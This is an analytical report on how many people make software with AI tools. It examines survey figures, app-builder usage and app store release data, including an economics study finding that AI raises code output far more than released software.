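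The British makers spent an average of 4.8 days and £101 on their latest project. With their time valued at the average wage of £114 a day, the total is about £650, though most people spent much less. If a small program would be worth £200 to you, it isn't worth making at £650, but it is if AI reduces the work to half a day, or £57. On this reasoning, 5% or 6% is a base rate from when making things took more time and money, and tools that reduce the work ought to raise it.

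How far they raise it depends partly on what work d covers. Baldwin and von Hippel include deciding what the thing should do, which AI reduces much less than it reduces the typing. It also depends on why people make things. In a survey of 408 Finnish makers, the largest group, 43%, were motivated mostly by the fun of the work and what they learned from it. Another 37% mainly wanted to use the result. AI helps the second group by reducing the work, but some of the first group wanted to do that work themselves. Others will find vibe coding fun, as Platformer's writer did.

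The British survey also suggests that a few people make things often, rather than most people making things occasionally. The makers reported an average of eight projects each in three years, which is about one project for every two adults in the population. If those projects had been spread at random, around 39% of adults would have had at least one, but only 6.1% did. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers checked only each person's latest project and assumed that the rest were genuine, but the measured gap is so large that most of it must be real. So Evans and Fried are right that builders have so far been a particular kind of person.

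That could still change if skill set those people apart. Of the British adults with a technical education, 12% were makers, compared with 4.7% of the others. AI might narrow that gap by supplying the skill. But involvement also matters a lot. Von Hippel and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of participants in several extreme sports had created or modified their equipment, and another in which 64% of people who sailed one class of small racing boat had done so. Most of them presumably weren't engineers, but they had used their equipment enough to know exactly what was wrong with it.

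### Why spreadsheets spread further

Spreadsheets reached far more non-programmers than macros did, and probably far more than HyperCard. The most obvious reason is that people could use them for work they already did. VisiCalc copied the ruled paper accountants used, so accountants knew what to put in the boxes. HyperCard offered an empty card that could become anything, which delighted people who had ideas but gave everyone else little reason to start.

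The results also came quickly and kept improving. A column of figures with one total is useful on the first afternoon, and Jennifer could add a new technique whenever she needed it. Many other tools have what *(R)evolution of Programming* (Krings, Bohn and Ludwig, 2025) describes as a wall, a point where users have to stop and learn many new concepts before they can go further. In HyperCard and Visual Basic, users reached this point when drawing buttons was no longer enough and they had to write code.

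Finally, a spreadsheet doesn't need to be deployed, that is, put somewhere other people can run it. Its maker can send the file to a colleague who already has Excel. Karpathy's menu app, by contrast, was running on his own computer long before he managed to get it online.

It is hard to say how much each of these advantages mattered, because there are so few tools to compare and because spreadsheets also benefited from employers who bought them and expected staff to use them. App builders now match two of the advantages, since they produce something that works within minutes and handle the hosting. But they can't give anyone a reason to build. Jeremy had a business plan due, while Sun had a far more powerful tool and spent months unable to think of anything to make.

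## How many people build software with AI today?

About one in ten American adults has used AI to help with code at least once, and roughly one in thirty does so in a given week. Both groups include professional programmers and others who could already code, so the number who are new to making software is smaller. That number is also much less certain, because the pollsters with the best samples didn't ask people whether they could program before they used AI.

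### What people tell pollsters

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 697 American citizens in April whether they had ever used AI to "assist in coding". Just 11% said yes, the lowest figure for any of the 23 tasks listed. By comparison, 60% had looked up the answer to a question, 31% had made or edited an image and 13% had generated poetry or lyrics. YouGov draws its samples from people who volunteer to take surveys, then weights the answers to match the population. With 697 respondents, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 14% because of sampling error alone.

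The phrase "assist in coding" also describes vibe coding poorly. A professional who asks a chatbot to explain an error message should say yes, although that isn't vibe coding. Someone who told Lovable to make a website for a birthday party might say no because they didn't think of it as coding. People seem to have found the question confusing, since 12% answered "not sure", more than for any other task.

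A 2026 poll by the opinion magazine The Argument got a similar result. *Americans want artisanal code* reports that 8% of respondents used AI for coding and 55% used it to look up information. The article doesn't give the sample size, so the poll is useful mainly as a rough check on YouGov's.

Ipsos (2026) has a better sample but asked a broader question. In March it surveyed 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI, using a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses, so people can't sign themselves up. Half of them had used an AI service in the past week. Of those, 37% had at some point used AI for technical work, which Ipsos described as maths, data analysis or programming. That comes to 18% or 19% of all adults. The share who have used AI for programming should be well below this, because many of these people will have been doing homework or analysing a spreadsheet. But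 this figure isn't a strict upper limit, because it leaves out people who had programmed with AI before but hadn't used it that week.

All three of these polls covered the United States, and none measured coding within a recent period. For the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, and asked what they had tried to use AI for in the last week, "even if it didn't work". On average across the six countries, 4% had tried it for programming or coding.

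| Survey | Who answered | What they had done | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2026 | US adult citizens | Ever used AI to assist in coding | 11% |
| The Argument, 2026 | Americans | Use AI for coding | 8% |
| Ipsos, March 2026 | US adults | Used AI in the past week, and ever used it for technical work | 18% or 19% |
| Ipsos, March 2026 | US adults | Used AI in the past week, and ever used a system that completes tasks on its own | 4% or 5% |
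| Reuters Institute, June and July 2025 | Adults in six countries | Tried AI for coding in the past week | 4% |

The Reuters Institute had asked the same question in 2024 and also got 4%. From 2024 to 2025, the share of people who used AI every week rose from 18% to 34%, so the share of weekly users trying it for coding fell from about 22% to about 12%. The people who took up AI that year mostly wanted information from it. The report suggests that those who wanted to code with AI were already doing so.

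This counts against the optimists' view, because vibe coding had been famous for four months by then and several app builders were on sale. But the researchers don't treat differences of two points or less as meaningful, so coding could have grown by a quarter without counting as a meaningful change. The survey also came before the winter of 2025, when Karpathy thinks coding agents began to work. It is good evidence that the first wave of tools didn't produce a rush of new makers, but it can't show the effect of the better tools since then.

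### Surveys that find many more

Some surveys give higher figures. *Vibe Coding Statistics* (2026), from the consumer privacy website All About Cookies, reports that 57% of Americans had heard of vibe coding and 13% had tried it. EMI Research Solutions (2026), a market research company, asked people which AI tool they preferred for various tasks, and 69% said they didn't use AI for help with coding. That leaves as many as 31% who do, almost three times YouGov's figure.

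Both samples probably contain too many people who like technology. In the All About Cookies survey, 83% of respondents used AI every week, compared with 50% in the Ipsos survey, and the Ipsos figure is much more likely to be right. If everyone who has tried vibe coding uses AI weekly, and weekly users in the two surveys are alike, a simple correction reduces the All About Cookies estimate of people who have tried vibe coding from 13% to 13 × 50/83, or about 8%, the same as The Argument's figure.

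EMI's 31% is harder to defend because it is well above the share of adults in the Ipsos survey who had used AI for any technical work, including maths. Asking people which tool they prefer also implies that they use one, which may encourage some who don't to name the chatbot they know best.

### People who say they would build

In a YouGov survey, a quarter of respondents said they hadn't used AI for coding but would consider it, and 52% said they hadn't and wouldn't. If everyone who would consider it went ahead, 36% of adults would have coded with AI at least once. That would be a large increase, but far short of the forecast that nearly everyone will make software.

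Much of the reluctance behind the 52% must be about AI in general rather than programming, because the same share said they wouldn't consider using AI to write an email, and 49% ruled out using it to create or edit video. People are also poor judges of whether they would use something they have never seen in action, as Sun was before she built her first tool.

All About Cookies found much more enthusiasm. In its survey, 59% of people had an idea for an app, tool or website, and 80% of those, or about 47% of all respondents, said they would build it if they didn't need to know how to code. App-building tools had already removed most of that need, yet only 13% of respondents had tried vibe coding.

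Some of this gap exists because 43% had never heard of vibe coding. But among people who had heard of it, fewer than one in four had tried it. Saying yes to a pollster is easier than building something, which takes an evening and a clear idea of what to make. The survey is still evidence against the claim that most people can't think of anything they would want, at least when asked directly. The most common idea, chosen by 21%, was an app for personal productivity. Plenty of companies already sell those, so many of these people could download one instead of building it.

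### Who they are

YouGov's answers differ a great deal between groups.

| Group | Ever used AI to assist in coding |
|---|---|
| Men | 15% |
| Women | 8% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 23% |
| Aged 30 to 44 | 16% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 8% |
| Aged 65 and over | 1% |
| No college degree | 11% |
| College degree | 13% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 6% |
| Family income $50,000 to $100,000 | 11% |
| Family income over $100,000 | 23% |

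Some of these groups contain fewer than 200 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the differences by age and income are too large to be due to chance, and the difference between men and women probably isn't due to chance either. People who code with AI therefore seem more concentrated in certain age, income and gender groups than the TikTok posters in Bestvater's survey were.

The small gap in coding between people with and without degrees is more surprising, because graduates were clearly ahead for most tasks on the list. For example, 40% of them had made or edited images with AI, compared with 27% of people without a degree. Students may explain the small gap in coding. The group without degrees includes everyone who is still at college, and students have coursework to do and a habit of using chatbots. Figures for older people without degrees would be a better test of whether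 AI has opened up programming to people with less education, but YouGov didn't publish them.

Most people who have used AI for coding can't be professional programmers. The 11 per cent of adult citizens who told YouGov they had used it amount to more than 25 million people, and only a few million people in the United States program for a living. But many more know how to program. In 2003, 12.6 million Americans said they programmed at work, and in the All About Cookies survey a little under one in eight people said they could code fluently. That share is almost the same as YouGov's, so the two groups could in principle be the same people, in which case AI would have created no new makers.

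They almost certainly aren't identical, as Chua, Moore and the Every essayist show. But the polls are consistent with anywhere from a few million newcomers to perhaps 15 million.

Surveys about work narrow the range a little. Ipsos asked employed people who had used AI in the past week whether they had started doing tasks at work that they wouldn't have done without it, and 15% of them, or about 5% of all adults, said yes. That group should include anyone who had begun making software for their job because of AI, as well as everyone who had begun translating documents or designing posters. So the share of adults who had recently started building software at work was probably well under 5% in March 2026. That doesn't include people who build software at home, as Sun did.

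In July, Epoch AI and Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults about ten kinds of task. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 57% of people whose work includes designing computer systems or software used AI for it, the highest rate of the ten. Only 10% of them said AI did most or all of the work. So vibe coding as Karpathy described it was still unusual among people who make software at work, and we can't tell how many of that 10% skipped reading the code.

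In the same survey, one in five workers said AI now handled at least one task they used to pass to a colleague or contractor. Chua described the same change at Semafor. The most common of these tasks were analysing data (7.1% of workers), reading documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). Software wasn't in the top three, so at most 5.3% of workers used AI for software work they used to pass to somebody else.

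It is harder to say how many people build software with AI outside the United States. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, the share of people who use AI each week ranged from 26% in Japan to 51% in Argentina. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom found that 54% of adults use AI tools, which is close to the American level, and that 79% of those aged 16 to 24 do. None of these surveys covers India or China, where a large share of the world's programmers live, so the American figures shouldn't be treated as global.

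### What people ask chatbots to do

AI companies' own records avoid the problem that people may forget what they have done with AI or not know what to call it. Chatterji and colleagues studied more than a million conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and found that 4.2% of messages were about computer programming.

It would be easy to read this as saying that 4.2% of ChatGPT's users program. The study can't show that, because people who program with a chatbot may send far more messages than people who ask it for recipes. In July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT some 18 billion messages a week. If 4.2% of those were about programming, that is about 756 million messages. The number of people behind them depends on how many each person sent:

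| Programming messages per person each week | People | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 151 million | 22% |
| 10 | 76 million | 11% |
| 50 | 15 million | 2% |
| 100 | 7.6 million | 1% |

Someone might send five messages to fix one formula, or a hundred in an afternoon to build an app. The same number of messages could therefore come from many people programming occasionally or a few programming intensively. The study also covered only consumer chat accounts, so it missed people who were coding with agents or through their employers.

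Anthropic publishes similar records for Claude in its Economic Index. In the September 2025 edition, 36% of conversations on Claude's chat service were about computing and mathematical tasks, mostly software. That is several times ChatGPT's share, but in the Ipsos survey only 3% of American adults had used Claude in the past week, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Such a figure depends heavily on whom a product attracts, so someone who looked only at Claude's records would think that programming was one of the main uses of AI.

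### Accounts, active users and subscribers

Companies that sell app builders publish much larger numbers than pollsters do, and they usually count accounts. Replit reported more than 40 million users in 2025, but it had been a website for learning and practising ordinary programming for years before it offered to build apps on request. GitHub's 180 million accounts similarly include every professional who has ever stored code there.

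Lovable is a useful case because it has published several kinds of user count, though the figures are now more than a year old. In July 2025 it reported 2.3 million active users and about 180,000 paying subscribers, or about 13 active users for every subscriber. The active users were only about 0.04% of the world's adults. Many others had signed up and left: that November, Lovable's chief executive said it had close to 8 million users in all.

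Lovable also said people were starting 100,000 new projects a day. The number of projects is an even worse measure of how many people build software than the number of accounts, because anyone who doesn't like the first result can throw it away and start another project.

The first independent evidence on whether users stayed was discouraging. In September 2025, analysts at Barclays reported that web traffic to Lovable had fallen about 40% from its peak and traffic to Vercel's v0 had fallen 64% since May. These declines fitted the blogger's story of friends who tried Lovable and soon stopped.

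But Lovable's annualized revenue doubled between July and November, from $100 million to $200 million. Traffic can fall while revenue grows, because people who visit once out of curiosity add traffic but no revenue, and the remaining customers may spend more. Lovable's chief executive responded to the doubts by saying that net dollar retention was above 100%, which means that the customers who were paying a month or a year earlier now pay more in total, even though some have left. If 100 customers each pay $20 a month, and 60 cancel while the other 40 go on to pay $55 each, revenue from the original group rises from $2,000 to $2,200. Net dollar retention is then 110%, even though most of the people building software have left.

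To judge whether mass creation is happening, it would help to know, from a source outside the company, what share of new users are still building after three or six months. A survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting other programs, provides partial evidence. It covered people who already build software with AI, and 54% of those without extensive coding experience said their tools were still in use. More than half (56%) were making something that customers or the public would see.

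That is a better result than Sora's, where fewer than 8% of users remained after a month, but the two figures measure different things. Zapier surveyed people who had already finished something, so it missed those who gave up early. The emphasis on customers also suggests that many respondents were building for a business, which gave them a reason to continue that a weekend hobbyist doesn't have. Zapier also has an interest in encouraging more people to build. Still, the survey shows that software by amateurs often survives, at least among those who get far enough to call themselves builders.

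### From users of one tool to a share of adults

A rough estimate can connect these numbers. Claude is a good starting point because pollsters have counted its users independently of Anthropic and many of those users write code. Epoch AI measured Claude's weekly use among American adults three times in March and April 2026 and got 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3%. The last figure, which has a margin of error from 3.4% to 5.4%, is equivalent to nearly 12 million people.

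Getting from there to the number of new makers takes three assumptions, none of which anyone has measured well:

- Between 20% and 60% of Claude's weekly users make or change software with it. The records of conversations suggest that coding is very common on Claude, but a few heavy users could account for much of it.
- For every such person, there are between half a person and two people who make software that week with other AI tools and don't use Claude. ChatGPT has many more users, but a smaller share of them code.
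- Between 25% and 60% of all these people didn't program before AI. This is the weakest assumption, and it rests mostly on how many adults could already code.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who used Claude in the past week | 3.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Share of them who made software with it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All AI makers for each one who uses Claude | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Adults who made software with AI that week** | **1.0%** | **3.4%** | **9.7%** |
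| Share of them who didn't program before | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| **Adults who are new makers** | **0.3%** | **1.4%** | **5.8%** |

In the middle column, about 9 million Americans make software with AI in a week, and nearly 4 million of them are new to it. The high column is hard to believe because it would require almost everyone who has ever coded with AI to do so every week. The middle figure of 3.4% fits the other evidence better, since the Reuters Institute found 4% across six countries a year earlier. Moore's guess that vibe coding attracts "maybe 1% of the population" is also reasonable.

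As a share of AI users, the figures are about twice as high. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 51% of American adults don't use chatbots, which agrees with the Ipsos survey. New makers would be about 3% of AI users. The estimate is for spring 2026, and both the tools and the number of people who use them have grown since.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the first of the five levels of making. The Reuters Institute counted failed attempts, and someone who had made a single request in 2023 could say yes to YouGov. A weekly figure gives weak evidence about the third level, whether people keep building. If 11% of adults have ever coded with AI and 3.4% do so in a given week, those who have ever done it do so about one week in three on average. Programmers must account for a lot of that. If they make up 2% of adults and code with AI every week, the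 other 9% of adults do so only about one week in six.

One week in six could mean that most of these people tried it once and stopped while a few carried on, as happened with Sora. It could also mean that most come back every month or two when they need something, which would be a healthy pattern for disposable software and would pass a generous version of the third test. A survey could distinguish the two by asking the same people several times over a year, or by asking people when they last made a program and whether they still use it. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) began a series in October that puts the same core questions to about 2,000 adults each month, and it could easily add questions like these.

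## Is more software being released, and is anyone using it?

Polls show roughly how many people have tried making software with AI, but they provide very little information about whether those people published it or whether anyone used it. App stores are a better source for this, because outsiders can track when each app appeared and estimate how many people downloaded or rated it.

In *Where's the Shovelware?*, the programmer Mike Judge (2025) used this kind of evidence to argue that AI coding tools weren't living up to the claims made for them. He had been an early enthusiast. Then he read a study by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which developers thought AI made them 20% faster when it actually made them 19% slower. He had too few records of his own work to show a clear effect either way.

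Shovelware is low-quality software that people produce in bulk. Judge argued that if so many developers had become so productive, there should be a flood of it, with new apps, websites and games of every kind, including 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam, the biggest online shop for PC games. His data showed no such flood.

Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, replied that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just as the tools were becoming good. Another blogger, Jerod Santo, had found Judge's question compelling but not quite convincing. The numbers had changed by the time Santo (2026) returned to it in February 2026, in *The shovelware cometh*.

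### App Store releases since 2016

The research firm Sensor Tower estimates how many new apps appear in Apple's App Store. The figures below come from two articles that use its data, The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) and The Information's *The Vibe Coding Effect?*

| Period | New apps in the App Store | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
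| 2016, the peak | About 890,000 | Not given |
| 2022, the low | About 420,000 | Not given |
| 2024 | About 460,000, calculated from a 48% fall since 2016 | Not given |
| 2025 | About 600,000 | Up 30% |
| January to March 2026 | 235,800 | Up 84% |
| January to June 2026 | About 560,000 | Roughly doubled |

There were about 324,000 new apps from April to June 2026, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025. We get this figure by subtracting the first quarter from the half-year total. If the pace of the first half continues, there will be about 1.1 million new apps in 2026.

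That would be a record, but people released far more apps in 2016, without AI, than in 2025. Evidently, the App Store can take in close to a million new apps a year even when only a tiny part of the public makes any.

*The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), from the rival research firm Appfigures, gives different numbers, with 557,000 new apps in 2025, up 24%, and a peak of 1 million in 2016. The 2025 counts may differ only because Appfigures published its count on December 5. If apps continued to appear at the same rate for the rest of the month, the total would have reached about 600,000, the same as Sensor Tower's.

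The gap for 2016 is harder to explain because Appfigures has the higher figure that year. The two firms may treat deleted apps differently. Apple and developers remove apps all the time, so a firm that counts old releases from the apps still on sale will miss many. A firm that checks the store only once a week will also miss apps released and removed between checks.

The growth rate for 2025 is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* reports that a16z put it at 24% using Sensor Tower's data, while The Information reports 30%, also from Sensor Tower. But releases were clearly rising fast, and the rise was speeding up. Releases in December 2025 were 60% higher than a year earlier, according to a16z. For the first quarter of 2026, Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* reports that Appfigures estimated an 80% rise, close to Sensor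 Tower's 84%.

AI is the most likely cause, given the timing, though Appfigures also credits proven ways to make money from apps and new ways to promote them on social media. It is less clear who is making the apps. The Star describes Marco Pérez, who spent seven weeks in the winter making a news app that has had 1,300 downloads and made about $500. He then took about a week to build an app that turns photos into postage stamps, which has had 20,000 downloads and made about $3,000. Pérez had never made a mobile app before, but he is a software engineer, so his apps added to Apple's total without increasing the number of people who can program.

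App Store downloads have hardly grown. People downloaded apps 35.4 billion times in 2025, 3% more than the year before, and 17.6 billion times in the first half of 2026, up 2%. These totals include established apps such as WhatsApp, so they could hide a large change in how many people use new ones. Measuring that would require tracking new apps separately.

### From code to releases

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) did that in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that is the most detailed study so far of how AI has affected the supply of software. They began with more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's private data on who used its AI tools.

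The study compared three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents complete a task on their own and submit a pull request.

The economists estimated each tool's effect with a matched event study. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who had never adopted any of the tools in the study. The partner had to be active on GitHub at the same point one year earlier, with about as many commits in the preceding eleven weeks. They chose partners from a year earlier because many programmers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 could have been using it privately. They then measured how much each developer's output changed from its earlier average, and took the difference between the two changes as the tool's effect.

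These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | About +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | About +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | About +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | About +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | About +30% |

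So developers who had all three kinds of tool would make almost three times as many commits but only about 30% more releases. The totals add results for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to results for people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers went through the whole change.

The 180% gain is an average of each developer's percentage gain, so total commits did not necessarily rise by 180%. Less active developers gained most. With supervised agents, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits.

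The estimate for releases is the least reliable. As a check, the economists ran the same analysis on developers who had started using Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Those developers made 23% more commits and 12% more releases. Docker may help people release software, but people also tend to adopt new tools at the start of a busy period. If that explains the 12%, it could also explain more than half of the 20% gain in releases from supervised agents. This problem matters much less for commits, because the gain from agents was more than four times the gain from Docker.

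The study also can't show whether AI is creating new makers. The economists included only developers who had been making commits at least eleven weeks before they adopted a tool, partly to exclude people who had opened an account just to try AI. They left out Replit and Lovable because those services are mainly for non-developers. For releases, they had to limit the sample to people who had released something in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage rise from zero can't be calculated. The 30% therefore excludes anyone who published their first program with AI's help.

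### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by modeling software production as a series of stages. Lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and so on up to releases. At each stage, somebody has to do further work on the previous stage's output, such as checking it or deciding what to include. If AI multiplies the code but people do no more checking than before, unchecked code piles up.

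How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A cook who runs short of butter can often use more oil, so the elasticity between the two is high. A car factory with too few wheels gains nothing from extra engines, so the elasticity between them is zero. The economists estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between code and human effort, much closer to the car factory example.

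With that value, and their estimate that a 1% rise in one stage's output raises the next stage's by about 0.75%, the formula for each step is

G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where A is the factor by which output grows at one stage and G is the factor by which it grows at the next. If AI doubles the amount of code, A is 2 and G is about 1.43, so the next stage produces 43% more. If AI writes ten times as much code, the next stage produces 59% more. Even an infinite supply of code would give the same 59% to the nearest whole number, because by then human effort is the only limit.

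The losses also build up from stage to stage. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, and the formula turns that into the following gains:

| Stage | Gain predicted by the formula | Gain the economists measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The economists chose the two numbers in the formula to fit these five results, so the match is less impressive than it looks. They call the model highly stylised. They also assume that people do as much work at every stage as before, but a programmer who spends less time writing code could spend more time checking it.

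The limit isn't permanent either. Supervised agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts, probably because they help with those stages directly. Claude Code's effect on commits also rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The study covers people who adopted these tools by the end of 2025, so its 30% figure for releases is probably too low for the agents of late 2026.

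The results show a flaw in Judge's argument that if AI made developers much more productive, they would release much more software. Developers can write several times as much code and release only slightly more software, so the lack of shovelware in early 2025 was weak evidence about whether AI helped them write code.

The model applies less well to personal software. Someone who makes a chore chart app for their own kitchen has no colleague to review the code and no release to prepare. They still have to decide what they want and check that it works, but they skip several of the stages where professional developers lose most of the gain.

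### The first three months of a new app

In the second half of their study, Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs in four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play for Android phones, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. For all but SourceForge, they also added up how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so they counted ratings there. The paper's abstract refers to usage across four marketplaces, but they didn't track early use on SourceForge in the same way.

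| Marketplace | New programs per month, earlier | New programs per month, 2026 | Total early use of new programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000, from 2023 to early 2025 | About 100,000 in April | Roughly flat |
| Google Play | About 42,000 in January 2025 | About 60,000 | Roughly flat |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023 | About 13,000 | Falling, as it was before 2025 |
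| SourceForge | A few hundred | No acceleration | Not compared |

The increase was very uneven. Google Play's 60,000 new apps a month is still only half its mid-2020 level of over 120,000. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before coding agents were available. The economists suggest that extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to have helped. Of the four, only the App Store had a sudden surge that closely matches the arrival of agents, so headlines about the App Store exaggerate the change in software as a whole.

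Total early use did not rise in any of the three stores where the economists measured it, but the share of new programs with almost no audience did. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. On Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%, and Android had a smaller increase. Mobile Marketing Reads' *1.4 million apps launched in 2025, but only 10% broke through* reports a similar result from a separate count by the research firm AppMagic, in which only about one new app in ten got meaningful attention that year.

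Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations and say they can't tell which is right. The extra apps may be worse, because AI makes an app easier to write but its maker still has to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people have limited attention, and search rankings and recommendations can promote only so many new apps. The second explanation resembles Shirky's account of blogs, in which each new blog made it harder for the typical blogger to find readers.

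The economists go further and conclude that the new apps have brought users no large benefit of any kind. They argue that either a new hit or a "long tail" of niche apps with small audiences would have raised total use. If people had switched from old apps to new ones that suited them better, total use might have stayed the same, but more of the new apps would have found at least a modest audience.

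The argument about hits is sound, but the other two are weaker than the economists suggest. A few popular apps collect most of the ratings, so a long tail of little-used apps would barely affect the total. If a month's new apps normally get a million ratings in total, 40,000 extra apps with one rating each would raise that by only 4%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good month.

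The number of apps with at least ten ratings can also rise while their share of releases falls. Suppose releases double from 100 to 200 and the share drops from 21% to 14%. The number would still rise by a third, from 21 to 28, even though each new app would be less likely to get that many ratings.

The economists note that they had barely a year of data on apps made with agents, and that people may take longer than that to discover new software. Ratings and downloads are also poor measures of how much an app is worth to its users. Still, if AI had produced many new apps that large numbers of people wanted, there should be some sign of it in at least one of the three stores.

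### Mobile games

Games are a useful check because most are made to attract players and make money. Naavik, a games industry consultancy, looked at releases on Steam and in the two big phone app stores.

Judge's Tetris clones still hadn't appeared on Steam by early 2026. The number of new PC games had grown in a roughly straight line since 2022, with no obvious jump when coding agents appeared. Developers had disclosed some use of AI in 14,449 games, about 11% of everything on Steam, but they would apparently have made those games anyway. Naavik thinks PC players' hostility to AI may be keeping newcomers away.

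Phone game releases, by contrast, rose so steeply that Naavik asked Sensor Tower whether its data was wrong. Sensor Tower confirmed the figures. Some of the growth on Android is a recovery from an artificial low. In 2023, Google began requiring new developers to verify their businesses, and people with new personal accounts to test their apps with at least 20 users, later 12, before release. It also removed a lot of spam in 2024. Android game releases had halved by mid-2024.

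Naavik then compared new publishers with those that had released another game in the previous twelve months. In the year to February 2026, their numbers changed as follows:

| Store | New publishers | Returning publishers |
|---|---|---|
| iOS | Up 21% | Down 7% |
| Android | Up 82% | Up 17% |

This is some of the best evidence that AI is bringing in new makers as well as helping existing ones. The newcomers also favoured simple games, such as board games and puzzles on iOS, which beginners could plausibly make with an app builder. But a "new" publisher could be a studio that last released a game two years ago, or a professional like Pérez who has moved into a different kind of software. Publishers in China accounted for the largest increase in the number of games, which Naavik reads as an already strong industry getting stronger.

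Naavik also found that publishers released 77% more games between December 2025 and February 2026 than in the preceding period, but the number that went on to earn more than $20,000 in March rose by only 14%. Naavik sees no significant change in the success rate, since nearly all games fail in both periods. Still, these figures imply that a game's chance of reaching $20,000 fell by about 36%. If the chance was 1 in 100 before, it was roughly 1 in 155 afterwards.

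The comparison isn't quite fair to the newer games because Naavik took both groups' earnings from the same month, when the older games had had more time to find players, though also more time to lose them. Worldwide revenue from mobile games was 4.5% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to 9to5Mac's *Non-gaming apps drove mobile spending growth in Q2 as games fell 4.5%*, so the new games were competing for less money.

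Naavik acknowledges that some of the new publishers may be hobbyists who are happy just to have made a game, so low earnings don't show that making these games was a mistake. Someone who publishes a puzzle game for fun and gets 30 players has reached the fifth level of making, but counts as a failure in Naavik's figures.

### Books and stock images

AI has also made it much easier to produce books and pictures, and Demirer and colleagues compare their results with research on both. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. But they also found that many of the extra books attracted a few readers each, and that together those readers gained a good deal. Demirer and colleagues couldn't find this long-tail benefit for apps.

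Goldberg and Lam studied a marketplace for stock images, the generic photographs and drawings that companies buy for websites and brochures. They found that AI greatly increased supply and took business from existing sellers, so buyers must have chosen many of the new images over the old ones.

AI led to many more releases in all three markets, but researchers found customers taking up much of the extra supply only in books and images. One likely reason is that people need new books and pictures more often than new apps. A reader who finishes a detective novel may want another the same evening, and a designer needs a different picture for every brochure. But someone whose calendar app works has no use for a second one, and switching means moving all their appointments. If this is right, cheap software will find fewer customers than cheap books, however good it is.

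Time could also explain the difference. People have been using chatbots to write books since the end of 2022, while coding agents that can build a whole app have been good for only about a year.

### Software that never reaches a store

Store data are good evidence about the fourth and fifth levels of making. Far more people or companies are publishing apps than two years ago, at least for Apple's devices. Most of the additional apps have found few users or none, which is bad news for anyone who hopes to earn a living from a vibe coded app.

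But the optimists' most plausible forecast is about personal software, and very little of that will ever be in a store. Its makers would have to submit it to Apple's reviewers to put it in the App Store, and find a dozen testers to put it on Google Play from a new personal account. A father who makes an app for his family of four would have to recruit testers from outside the family. Demirer and colleagues list software that companies make for their own staff as another important omission, so tools like the ones Chua built for her newsroom are missing too.

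There are also far too few new apps to test a claim about the whole public. Even if a different American had made each of the 560,000 apps that reached the App Store in the first half of 2026, those people would be only 0.2% of American adults. The rough estimate from polls and usage data was that 3.4% make software with AI in a single week, so most of what they make must stay out of the stores.

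Some personal software reaches the app stores, where researchers will count it as unsuccessful. An app that a family of four uses every day can get at most four ratings, which is below the threshold of ten that Demirer and colleagues used. Such apps are probably a small share of the 86% that missed the threshold, because people who go through Apple's review usually want an audience. But researchers can't tell from ratings whether nobody wanted an app or only its maker needed it.

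Millions of people could be using software they made for themselves without any visible effect on app store downloads. People who build their own apps should download fewer, but downloads are still growing slowly, so there is no sign of that yet. The same estimate implies that about 9 million Americans make software with AI in a typical week. If each of them built one app a month that they would otherwise have downloaded, the App Store would lose about 108 million downloads a year, or 0.3% of its total. Sensor Tower's estimates are too rough to reveal a change of that size.

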